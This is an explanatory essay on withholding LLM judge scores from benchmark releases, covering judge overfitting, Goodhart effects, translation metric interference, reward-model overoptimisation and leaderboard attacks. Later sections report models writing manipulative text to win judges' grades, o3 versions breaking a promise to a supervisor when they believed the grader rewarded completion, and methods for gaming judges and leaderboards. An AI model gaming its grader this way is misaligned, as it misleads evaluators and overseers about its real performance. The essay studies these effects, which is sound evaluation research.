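# Withholding Judge Scores from a Public Benchmark Release

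## What does a benchmark release contain, and why would its makers keep the judge scores back?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare AI models. When every task has one short right answer, as in a multiple-choice test, a few lines of code can grade the answers. Many benchmarks now ask for free text instead, such as a legal analysis or an answer drawn from a long document, and two good answers may have few words in common. Human graders can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. Benchmark makers therefore often use a judge, which is an automatic evaluator, usually a language model, that follows a prompt and a rubric (a list of the points on which to grade an answer).

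A benchmark's makers have to decide how much of it to publish. They can release the questions, the correct answers and the tested models' responses, but withhold the judge's scores and perhaps the judge itself. Makers who do this fear that developers would otherwise tune their models to score well with that particular judge. Critics object that nobody can check the results without the scores.

### From a query to a score

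*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions; the current version has 3,000. A model receives one question (the query) and writes a reply (the generation). A judge model then compares the generation with the reference answer, which the makers consider correct. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test. A judge score is the grade the judge gives one generation on one query: correct, incorrect, partial answer or not attempted.

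The judge scores then combine into aggregate scores, the figures that appear on a leaderboard. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model got right. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, looks only at the rest:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Suppose the judge grades 100 answers and finds 50 correct, 20 incorrect, 10 partial and 20 not attempted. Accuracy is 50%, and the hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If a stricter judge counts the ten partial answers as incorrect, the answers and the accuracy are unchanged, but the hallucination rate rises to 30/50, or 60%. Artificial Analysis gives one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average over nine evaluations, so the stricter judge would lower this model's index score by one point. Someone who sees only the aggregates can't tell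 whether the hallucination rate is high because the model guesses when it doesn't know or because the judge is strict.

Other benchmarks grade the parts of an answer separately. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), which evaluates an agent for geographical questions, an exact match with the reference scores 1.0 without calling the judge, and an empty response scores 0. For any other response, the judge scores each element of the answer from 0 to 1, and the query's score is the mean. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents from the company Surge AI, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. When Artificial Analysis runs it, the judge assesses one criterion at a time, without seeing the source document or the model's name, and the headline figure counts only attempts that pass every criterion. An answer that meets twelve of thirteen criteria adds nothing to the headline figure,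 though it would score 92% on the benchmark's secondary measure. Such rules for combining scores are part of the judge configuration, along with the judge's model, prompt, rubric and settings.

### The parts of a release

A maker can publish or withhold each of the following separately.

| Part | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | Run another model on the same test |
| Reference answers or rubrics | Decide whether an answer is right, by hand or with a judge of one's own |
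| Generations | Read what a model wrote, and grade it without paying to run the model again |
| Judge configuration | Apply the makers' own grading to a new model |
| Judge scores | Recompute the aggregates and, with the generations at hand, find answers that the judge got wrong |
| Aggregate scores | Rank the models |
| Human labels | Measure how often the judge agrees with people |

Some parts of a release can replace others. The public set of *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has no reference answers, but each of its 900 cases comes with 30 yes-or-no rubric items, which are enough for a user with a judge to score a new model.

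The parts of a release also support different checks, some of which take much more work than others. *MemStrata* (2026), a report on a memory system for language models, distinguishes these checks. The lightest uses the saved judgments to confirm that no question is missing and that the arithmetic is right. It calls no model and does not count as replication. A heavier check sends the original requests to the model again and collects new outputs, which a compatible judge then grades with the recorded rubric. Without the judge scores, the light check is impossible. The model can still be rerun and its outputs graded again, but the results are harder to interpret. If the new score is two points lower, the makers may have made a mistake, or the new judge may only be slightly stricter.

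### Private items, private judges, private scores

People who call a benchmark "private" may mean quite different things by it.

Withholding may mean that the makers keep test items private. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal reasoning, has 498 public cases, complete with rubric, judge prompt and citation-matching rules, so its grading method is open. Its leaderboard uses 500 other cases that the makers will never publish, and they hold 672 more in reserve. This is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of queries or reference answers in a model's training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, follows the same plan and acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot rerun its items to replicate a specific score. In September the commercial tester Artificial Analysis (2026) put more weight on held-out test sets "to prevent gaming", and by the count in *NitiBench+*, 60%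 of the firm's current Index rests on private test sets or held-out answers. The firm's knowledge test has both a public and a private set of questions. When the current version came out in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on the two sets correlated at 0.991, according to Artificial Analysis. With that as a baseline, if scores on the public questions later pull ahead, contamination is the likely cause.

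Withholding the judge is different from withholding its scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models withstand prompts written to get round their safeguards. It publishes the judge's rubric and measured error rates, but reserves the judge's component models, prompts, thresholds and aggregation rules for authorised reviewers, on the ground that developers can optimise against an open judge. A release can keep its judge private and still include scores. For example, the Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) includes a reference label for every response but omits the reference judge's prompts.

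A release that withholds only the judge scores still makes the queries, references and generations public, and perhaps even the judge. Clean examples are hard to find, but Redpine, a company that sells scientific search, comes close. For its set of 179 biomedical questions, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) lists as public the reference answers, every model answer, the code of two judges and both judges' verdicts on each question. The company withholds the second judge's probabilities and confidences, and the labels from its human experts. Readers can therefore see whether the second judge passed an answer, but not whether it was a close call.

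Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, publish their judges and prompts in full, along with all the judgements on their benchmark of clinical notes, even though they build evaluation tools commercially. They withhold only the judgements from a run on notes from three commercial products, because of the products' terms of service rather than anything to do with tuning. The terms differ on republication, so Fox and colleagues release neither the notes nor the judgements of them.

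Benchmark releases rarely withhold only the judge scores, probably because doing so accomplishes little unless the judge is hidden too. If the generations and the judge configuration are both public, anyone willing to pay for the computing can run the judge and recover the scores, with some random variation.

### Content and design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. Content covers the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching outputs to the key, and the procedure for combining individual scores into a summary figure. Design covers the construct, which is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the evidence that the scores measure it. They want content private and design public, following the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, whose makers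 guard the live questions but publish the test specifications and validation studies.

On this scheme, the judge should stay private because a decision rule counts as content, but the queries and answer keys count as content too. A release that publishes both and hides only the judge exposes most of what Truong and colleagues would protect, so its makers can't use their argument to justify the whole package. That argument is largely about models that memorise a test, and hiding the judge doesn't protect against memorisation, since a model that recites the reference answer will score well with any competent judge.

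The line between content and design is also blurry for grading. Truong and colleagues count the decision rule as content, yet they list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design should disclose, and a language-model judge's rubric is both. MLCommons in effect splits the judge, making the rubric public and keeping the prompts and thresholds private. The scores are harder to place, since they are a product of the content but appear in neither list. The usual evidence that a judge can be trusted is a comparison of its scores with human labels, so withholding every score also hides some of the design. A published agreement rate makes up for part of this loss. *M-GATE* relies on this kind of evidence, arguing that scores on unseen items can be trusted because the judge panel did well against professional annotators.

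### The case for keeping the scores back

The case comes down to three claims, and they are not equally strong.

*Published scores can help developers tune a model to one judge.* A model overfits to a judge when it gains score by fitting that judge's peculiarities rather than by giving better answers. Thousands of graded generations would give developers examples of what the judge scores highly. They could study these examples or use them to train a surrogate judge, a model that imitates the private one. The warning from Maple and colleagues concerns open judges, though, and applies to open scores only if the scores reveal a good deal about the judge.

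Publishing individual judge scores makes one scoring implementation the definition of the benchmark, which is a reason to withhold them. But a leaderboard average fixes the judge's scale about as firmly as 3,000 single grades do, and few makers would give up the leaderboard. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for AI agents, found that judges use different absolute scales, with stronger models generally grading more conservatively, and recommends against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both run the GDP.pdf tasks, but with different judges and different ways of feeding in the documents, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are "not directly comparable". Once an official table of scores exists, a newcomer who wants a place in it has to use the official judge, however dated. Artificial Analysis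 still grades HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, with the old GPT-4.1, presumably to stay in line with earlier results.

Anyone can still assess the models independently using the released queries, references and generations. They can re-score the generations, which means grading them again with a different judge or with human raters. Before language-model judges became common, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, urged researchers to release their models' outputs so that others could develop and validate metrics on them. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, includes a script that runs one or more other judges over finished results without running the tested models again. *AttuneBench* encourages researchers to use the script to check that a finding is not an artefact of one judge. The script shows that re-scoring is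 practical, but not that a second judge would reach the same result.

### The case against

Opponents of withholding object first that it leaves results nobody can check. Averages alone don't allow such checks, so some makers release much more detailed data. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a benchmark of financial models built by AI agents, includes every scoring input as data, so that third parties can recompute any reported number or dispute any rubric. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, describes a planned release of about 541,000 individual judgments with the judges' reasoning, which will let users apply their own metrics or aggregation methods.

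The other objection is that the secrecy protects little. A developer who has the queries and the reference answers can tune a system against any competent judge, and this may well raise its scores from the private judge too. Protection against tuning is also in tension with the independent assessment described in the third claim. If an outsider's judge closely reproduces the private grades, a developer can build the same judge and tune to it. If it doesn't, the outsider is assessing something slightly different and can't confirm the published numbers.

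Judges may also fall between these two cases, agreeing about which models are better but differing in their quirks. The judge comparison in *EnterpriseClawBench* looks somewhat like this. Capable judges placed the strong systems in the upper tier and the weak ones in the lower, whatever scale they used, and most of the disagreement was in the middle of the ranking. Outsiders could then confirm the broad order with their own judge without learning the private judge's quirks. How much this helps depends on how much of the gain from tuning to one judge would carry over to another.

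## How does a system come to overfit one judge?

Every judge overrates some answers, perhaps because it is generous to long ones or misses a certain kind of mistake. A developer who uses a judge to choose among answers will therefore tend to pick ones it overrates, even without trying to exploit it. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be and how much of it would carry over to another judge.

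### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Write the judge score of an answer as

J = q + b

where q is the answer's true quality and b is the judge's error on that answer. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a query and the developer keeps the one with the highest J. Quality varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1, and the judge's error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both average zero, follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent of each other.

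The variances of independent quantities add, so J has a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer therefore has an average judge score of 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97, whereas an answer picked at random would average zero.

Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in J, and under these assumptions it also accounts for 80% of the gain from choosing. Of the 1.97 points gained, 1.58 come from better quality and 0.39 from the judge's error. The developer gets a much better answer, but the gain in the judge's score is a quarter larger than the gain in quality.

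Not every error has this effect. If a judge adds half a point to every answer, the developer still picks the same one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training models with rubric-based judges, uses this fact to measure overfitting. It tracks whether the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family grows, because a fixed bias in either judge can't make it grow. Random errors matter less too. They can lead the developer to pick answers that got a lucky grade, but the judge is unlikely to repeat those grades when it scores the answers again for the leaderboard. The lasting part of b comes from errors the judge makes consistently on particular kinds of answers.

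Developers can also choose among 16 versions of a whole system by aggregate score. Errors that differ from query to query then largely cancel out, so b consists mostly of tendencies that persist across the whole test, such as scoring long answers too high.

### Checking with a second judge

Suppose a second judge grades the chosen answers. Its errors are as large as the first judge's and correlate with them at 0.6, perhaps because the two models were trained on similar data. On average, the second judge repeats 60% of the first judge's error of 0.39, or about 0.24, so it gives the chosen answers 1.82 instead of the correct 1.58. A judge whose errors were unrelated to the first judge's would get the average right.

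The size of the error depends on how hard the developer searches and on how much the answers differ in quality to begin with:

| Answers to choose from | Standard deviation of quality | Rise in judge score | Real gain in quality | First judge's error | Second judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

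The last row is the troubling one for a benchmark of strong models. When the answers are all about equally good, the judge's peculiarities have more influence on which one is chosen, and half of the apparent gain is error.

Keeping a benchmark's judge private may only partly prevent inflated scores. Suppose a developer selects answers with another judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the private judge's. In this example, the private judge will overrate the selected answers by 0.24. If the developer had selected answers with the private judge itself, the inflation would have been 0.40, so hiding the judge reduces it by 40%.

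The correlation between two judges' errors is hard to observe. Judges may agree because they both recognise good answers or because they make the same mistakes. In the example, two judges' scores would correlate at 0.80 even if their errors were unrelated, because both respond to quality, and at 0.92 if their errors correlated at 0.6. Telling these two causes apart takes human ratings or some other measure that doesn't share the judges' mistakes.

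### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its spread to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

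In the example above, Goodhart's law holds only mildly. The judge score is a worse guide than it looks, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied when the effect is worse. They start from the same equation, with a measure equal to the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and examine how well the measure and the goal correlate among the top-scoring options. That correlation depends on the tails of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur.

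With normally distributed errors, the correlation among the top options shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher makes the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong Goodhart's law; in the weak version, further optimisation is merely useless. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that if the measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.89, and choosing the best of 16 keeps only the top 6%.

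For a judge, a thick tail would mean that some rare kinds of answer get a very high grade for no good reason. A developer who samples 16 ordinary answers may never find one, but a training process that makes millions of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well probably will.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, makes a similar distinction, using a list of four mechanisms by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The best-of-16 example is "regressional" Goodhart, which the paper describes as the easiest to beat. Anyone who knows the two variances can multiply the chosen answer's score by 0.8 to get its expected quality. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers into a range where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. No fixed discount helps there, because nobody has observed the judge on such answers.

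### Metric interference in machine translation

Machine translation is a good field in which to look for these effects. Its researchers have long used automatic metrics, which play the part of the judge, and they still collect human ratings to compare with them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied what they call metric interference, in which developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Normally a metric M computes

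score = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the source text, h(x) the system's translation and r a reference translation. Under interference the translation itself depends on a metric M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or a metric that shares some of M's errors. The interference is direct when a metric picks among finished translations, as in the best-of-16 example. It is indirect when the metric influences the system's weights, for instance when developers use it to filter the training data.

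To test direct interference, Pombal and colleagues had the translation model Tower-v2-7B write 20 Chinese versions of each English passage. They then used COMET, a neural network that scores translations, to compare the versions with one another and kept the one closest to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The selected translations scored 88.38 on COMET, up from 87.22 for the model's ordinary output. But chrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference translation, fell from 43.23 to 39.75, and the word-matching metric BLEU fell by about as much.

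According to a published conversion from score differences to human preferences, such a gain in COMET would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here. To see what a real improvement looks like, they compared the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric to choose either model's translations. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of the passages. When COMET was used to choose translations, the two metrics agreed on about 63% of the passages, and on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Only scores for individual passages can show that the disagreement in the averages comes from a minority of translations.

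The same happened with a language-model judge, which is closer to what benchmarks use. When Prometheus 2, a model built for grading, chose among Chinese-to-English translations, its average score for them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their scores on two older metrics fell, from 81.58 to 80.78 on COMET and from 49.80 to 46.99 on chrF. InstructScore, another language-model judge, also gave the chosen translations slightly higher scores than before.

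Indirect interference was milder. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs, selected from 10 million by a different metric each time. Each metric gave its best score to the copy trained on its own selection, so the scores couldn't show which filter was best. But most metrics also scored the copies trained on filtered data above those trained on random data, so the improvement was probably real. Filtering with the metric CometKiwi, for example, raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57.

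Developers who know about this problem often optimise with one metric and report another. This works only if the metrics' errors are unrelated, but neural metrics tend to be trained on similar data. When BLEURT, another neural metric, was used to choose the translations, COMET scores were again too high for the corresponding chrF scores, though the distortion was smaller than when COMET was used. COMET corresponds here to the second judge in the example, and its scores still contain part of the error.

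### A correction that needs the individual scores

Pombal and colleagues also propose a remedy, MINTADJUST, which trains a model on translations by systems that didn't use COMET. The model predicts a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. For the system that did use COMET, these predictions replace the actual COMET scores, which removes the excess when COMET rates a passage much higher than the other metrics suggest.

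MINTADJUST was tested on data from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition with human ratings. One entry had used COMET to choose its translations, and it came first in every language pair by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. The test measures how closely a metric's comparisons between that entry and its rivals match the human comparisons, including how confident they are. Over all systems, MINTADJUST scored 0.8278, essentially the same as plain COMET's 0.8277. Among the strongest systems, it scored slightly higher than COMET, at 0.685 against 0.678. A variant with different inputs reached 0.866 over all systems, but it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so some of that gain may come from selection.

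Even a stronger correction couldn't work from a table of averages, because fitting it requires COMET's score for each translation by the unaffected systems. Anyone can compute these scores because COMET is public. If the judge were private and its scores weren't released, nobody outside the benchmark could fit such a correction.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The organisers of the 2025 competition, WMT25, published an automatic ranking first and a human one later. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. For most languages, the automatic ranking averaged five scores to keep any single metric from dominating. Two came from language-model judges that used the same grading method,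 GEMBA, and three came from neural metrics. The organisers had hoped the judges would counteract the bias, but some participants had already used GEMBA to train their systems.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters disagreed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in their ratings, reaching the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs they rated. The table gives human scores out of 100 for some of these pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all the pairs shown. Human translations are ranked alongside the systems, and a range of places means a statistical tie.

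| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score (place) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score (place) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| Czech | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) |
| Russian | 80.2 (2) | 83.4 (1) |
| Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| Icelandic | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |

The organisers suggest that the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers trained it using scores from two automatic scorers similar to the official judges. One was a larger version of XCOMET than the ranking used. The other was GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge model, where the ranking used GPT-4.1 and Command A. If that is the explanation, the system overfitted to the scorers used in training, which also raised its scores from the official judges.

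The results don't show how much of the system's lead on automatic metrics was error, since there was no version without this training to compare it with. The 7-billion-parameter system was clearly good, as it was the best entry in its class (small models with open weights and public training data) in 10 language pairs. The Egyptian Arabic result also has a more specific cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, a mistake that the organisers think metrics would likely overlook. Optimising a system for such metrics would not train it to avoid that mistake.

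Choosing by metric can also bring large real gains. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used a quality metric to choose among up to 1,024 translations by models of various sizes. Four bilingual annotators then rated the English-to-Japanese results for 50 passages per model size. The average human rating rose from 44.7 to 67.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for a 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller gain would be expected if a strong model's translations differ less in quality.

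Their results are also a reason to be cautious about the drop in chrF in the COMET experiment. Human raters scored the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates slightly higher than a 32-billion-parameter model with a single attempt, but BLEU and a variant of chrF ranked the smaller model lower. A good translation loses points on these metrics if it is worded differently from the reference, so a fall in chrF doesn't prove that quality fell.

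The same procedure failed for translation into Icelandic, a language the models handled badly. All but the largest model often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, the neural metrics gave such text higher scores, while BLEU and the chrF variant dropped. The metric's errors were large and concentrated in a kind of text the models produced often, so searching more candidates made the translations worse.

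### Training against a judge

Developers who train a model on a judge's scores search much harder for high-scoring answers than those who choose from finished answers. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers, and developers train chatbots to raise that score. Because human comparisons are expensive, the OpenAI researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its scores, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

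The gold score at first rose along with the proxy score and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found formulas for this curve. They measure how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The change in gold score, R, is then

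best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the early gain in gold score and β how quickly overoptimisation eats into it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Choosing the best of 16 corresponds to a d of about 1.35. The researchers arrived at the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

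Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. This gives a rough idea of how many published grades a developer might have needed to imitate a judge. Today's language models start out as competent judges, so they may need far fewer grades.

Gao and colleagues also considered the case where the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, which is the same model as J = q + b. In this model, the gold score always rises with the proxy if the noise is normally distributed. They saw the gold score fall, so something beyond ordinary selection on noise contributed, such as the thick tails or the unfamiliar answers discussed above.

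The GPT-3 models in these experiments are long out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its grades. They then trained language models to get high scores from the small judges. When the small judges graded without reasoning first, most of the models eventually got the highest possible score from them, while the gold judge's scores fell.

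With small judges that reason before grading, the gold judge's scores kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a model with very high scores had stopped doing its tasks and was writing manipulative text that got good grades. The same approach worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with a different judge, different questions and a different grading format. There the small model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with a baseline model, a higher rate than several far stronger systems achieved. Checking the scores with this second judge would not have revealed the problem, because it made the same mistake as the first.

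The trick also worked on the gold judge only when the small judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. Reasoning judges that had learned from the grades alone agreed with the gold judge almost as well (85.1 against 85.9 on an agreement scale, for the smaller size), but models trained using these judges overfitted to them in the ordinary way and did badly with the gold judge. This is one set of experiments with fairly small models, but it suggests that publishing a judge's explanations may be riskier than publishing its scores.

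### Errors in the judge and errors in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what b consists of when a judge follows a rubric. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions using one judge's grades, and had three stronger judges from different companies check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many all three stronger judges rejected.

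With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share grew from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as giving credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. Even judges of very different strength therefore seem to make related errors. Researchers can normally only infer such errors from disagreements like these. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them.

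A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare answers from before and after training. The checkers favoured the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, so adding more material usually raised the score.

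Part of the error b in J = q + b comes from the rubric, and every judge that applies the same rubric shares it. A benchmark that publishes its rubric but hides its judge still lets anyone overfit to this part. Outsiders who regrade the answers with the published rubric will repeat the error and may take the agreement as confirmation.

### Models that aim at the grader

In all these cases, a developer or a training process found by trial and error what the judge overrates. A model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model aiming for a high grade and one aiming to do the task well behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work.

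The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Simply stating this in the prompt wouldn't have worked as well, since a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the grader gap as

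grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite

with the other authority, here the leadership, always wanting the reverse of what the grader wants.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewards finishing and 9% if it believed the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version also sided with the grader more often on harmless questions of coding style, while its attitude to other authorities changed comparatively little.

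Training a model to exploit its scoring had a similar effect. In one coding-style test, the average gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to do this. The o3 versions had no safety training, so their results may not hold for the released o3, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Still, more training against graders seems to make models more responsive to what they expect a grader to reward.

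The two copies learned the grader's preferences from documents describing them, without seeing any of its grades. This is awkward for a benchmark's makers because a published rubric is also such a document, as is a paper explaining how a judge works, and both may end up in the training data of later models. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

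## How much do published scores reveal about a judge?

Developers can learn from a judge's scores in two ways. They can submit a system, see its score, change something and submit again, or they can study a one-time release of the judge's scores for existing answers. A one-time release gives no feedback on a new model, but developers can use the scored answers to train a surrogate judge.

### Raising a score with random guesses

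The best-known analysis of repeated feedback comes from machine-learning competitions that have no language-model judge. Participants receive test items without the correct labels, submit a label for each item and see what share they got right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that raises this score without any knowledge of the task. Suppose every correct label is either 0 or 1. The attacker then takes three steps:

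1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. Take a majority vote of the kept lists on each item, and submit the result.

A random list gets half of the n items right, give or take about √n/2. With 4,000 items, that means 2,000 correct labels, give or take 32. The lists that survive the second step have about 25 more correct labels than expected, so each of their labels is right with a probability of about 50.6%. One such list is almost useless, but the vote pools hundreds of them. The correct label's average lead in the vote grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the random variation in the vote grows only with the square root of that number. The final list beats 50% by roughly

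gain ≈ 0.22 × √(k/n)

Blum and Hardt prove that the gain from k submissions on n items grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Approximating the votes with a normal distribution gives a gain of about 0.22√(k/n). By this formula, 1,000 random lists on 4,000 items raise the score by 11 points, to 61%. Four times as many submissions would double the gain, and four times as many items would halve it. On a test of 500 items, 125 submissions are enough for the same 11 points.

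The attacker's gain does not carry over to other items. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The attacker's final list did well on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000.

### The Ladder

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the leaderboard keeps each participant's best score so far and shows a new score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. The attacker then no longer learns which random lists scored slightly above 50%. Each reported improvement also raises the score that the next one must beat, and k random lists produce only about log k reported improvements.

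The rule limits other strategies too. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows about 100 improvements at most, however often someone submits. Blum and Hardt use this to show that the leaderboard's error grows no faster than

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the attack makes it grow with √(k/n). The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so thousands of extra submissions make little difference. In a version for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In the simulation, this version kept the error within what one would expect by chance from the best of k random lists.

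Later work found limits to the rule. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) pointed out that a participant can evade it by opening a new account for every submission, and calculated that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million test items, far more than most competitions have. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder still leaks information when an attacker makes one small change at a time, and proposed adding randomness to the reported scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proved that a randomised Ladder has a better guarantee, with an error that shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

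Ordinary participants seem to do much less damage than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions. They found little overfitting to correct, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. Their explanation is that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their best one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

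### Feedback from a judge

Scores in these competitions can reveal only the answer key, but a judge's scores can also reveal how the judge grades, possibly after very few submissions.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 queries and a private judge, and anyone may submit answers. A developer submits a short version of every answer, then a long version. The short versions score 60% and the long ones 66%. If the judge gave the two versions different verdicts on 100 of the queries, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points, so the developer can conclude from two submissions that this judge gives long answers higher grades. The developer still doesn't know whether the long answers are better, but doesn't need to know that to get a higher score.

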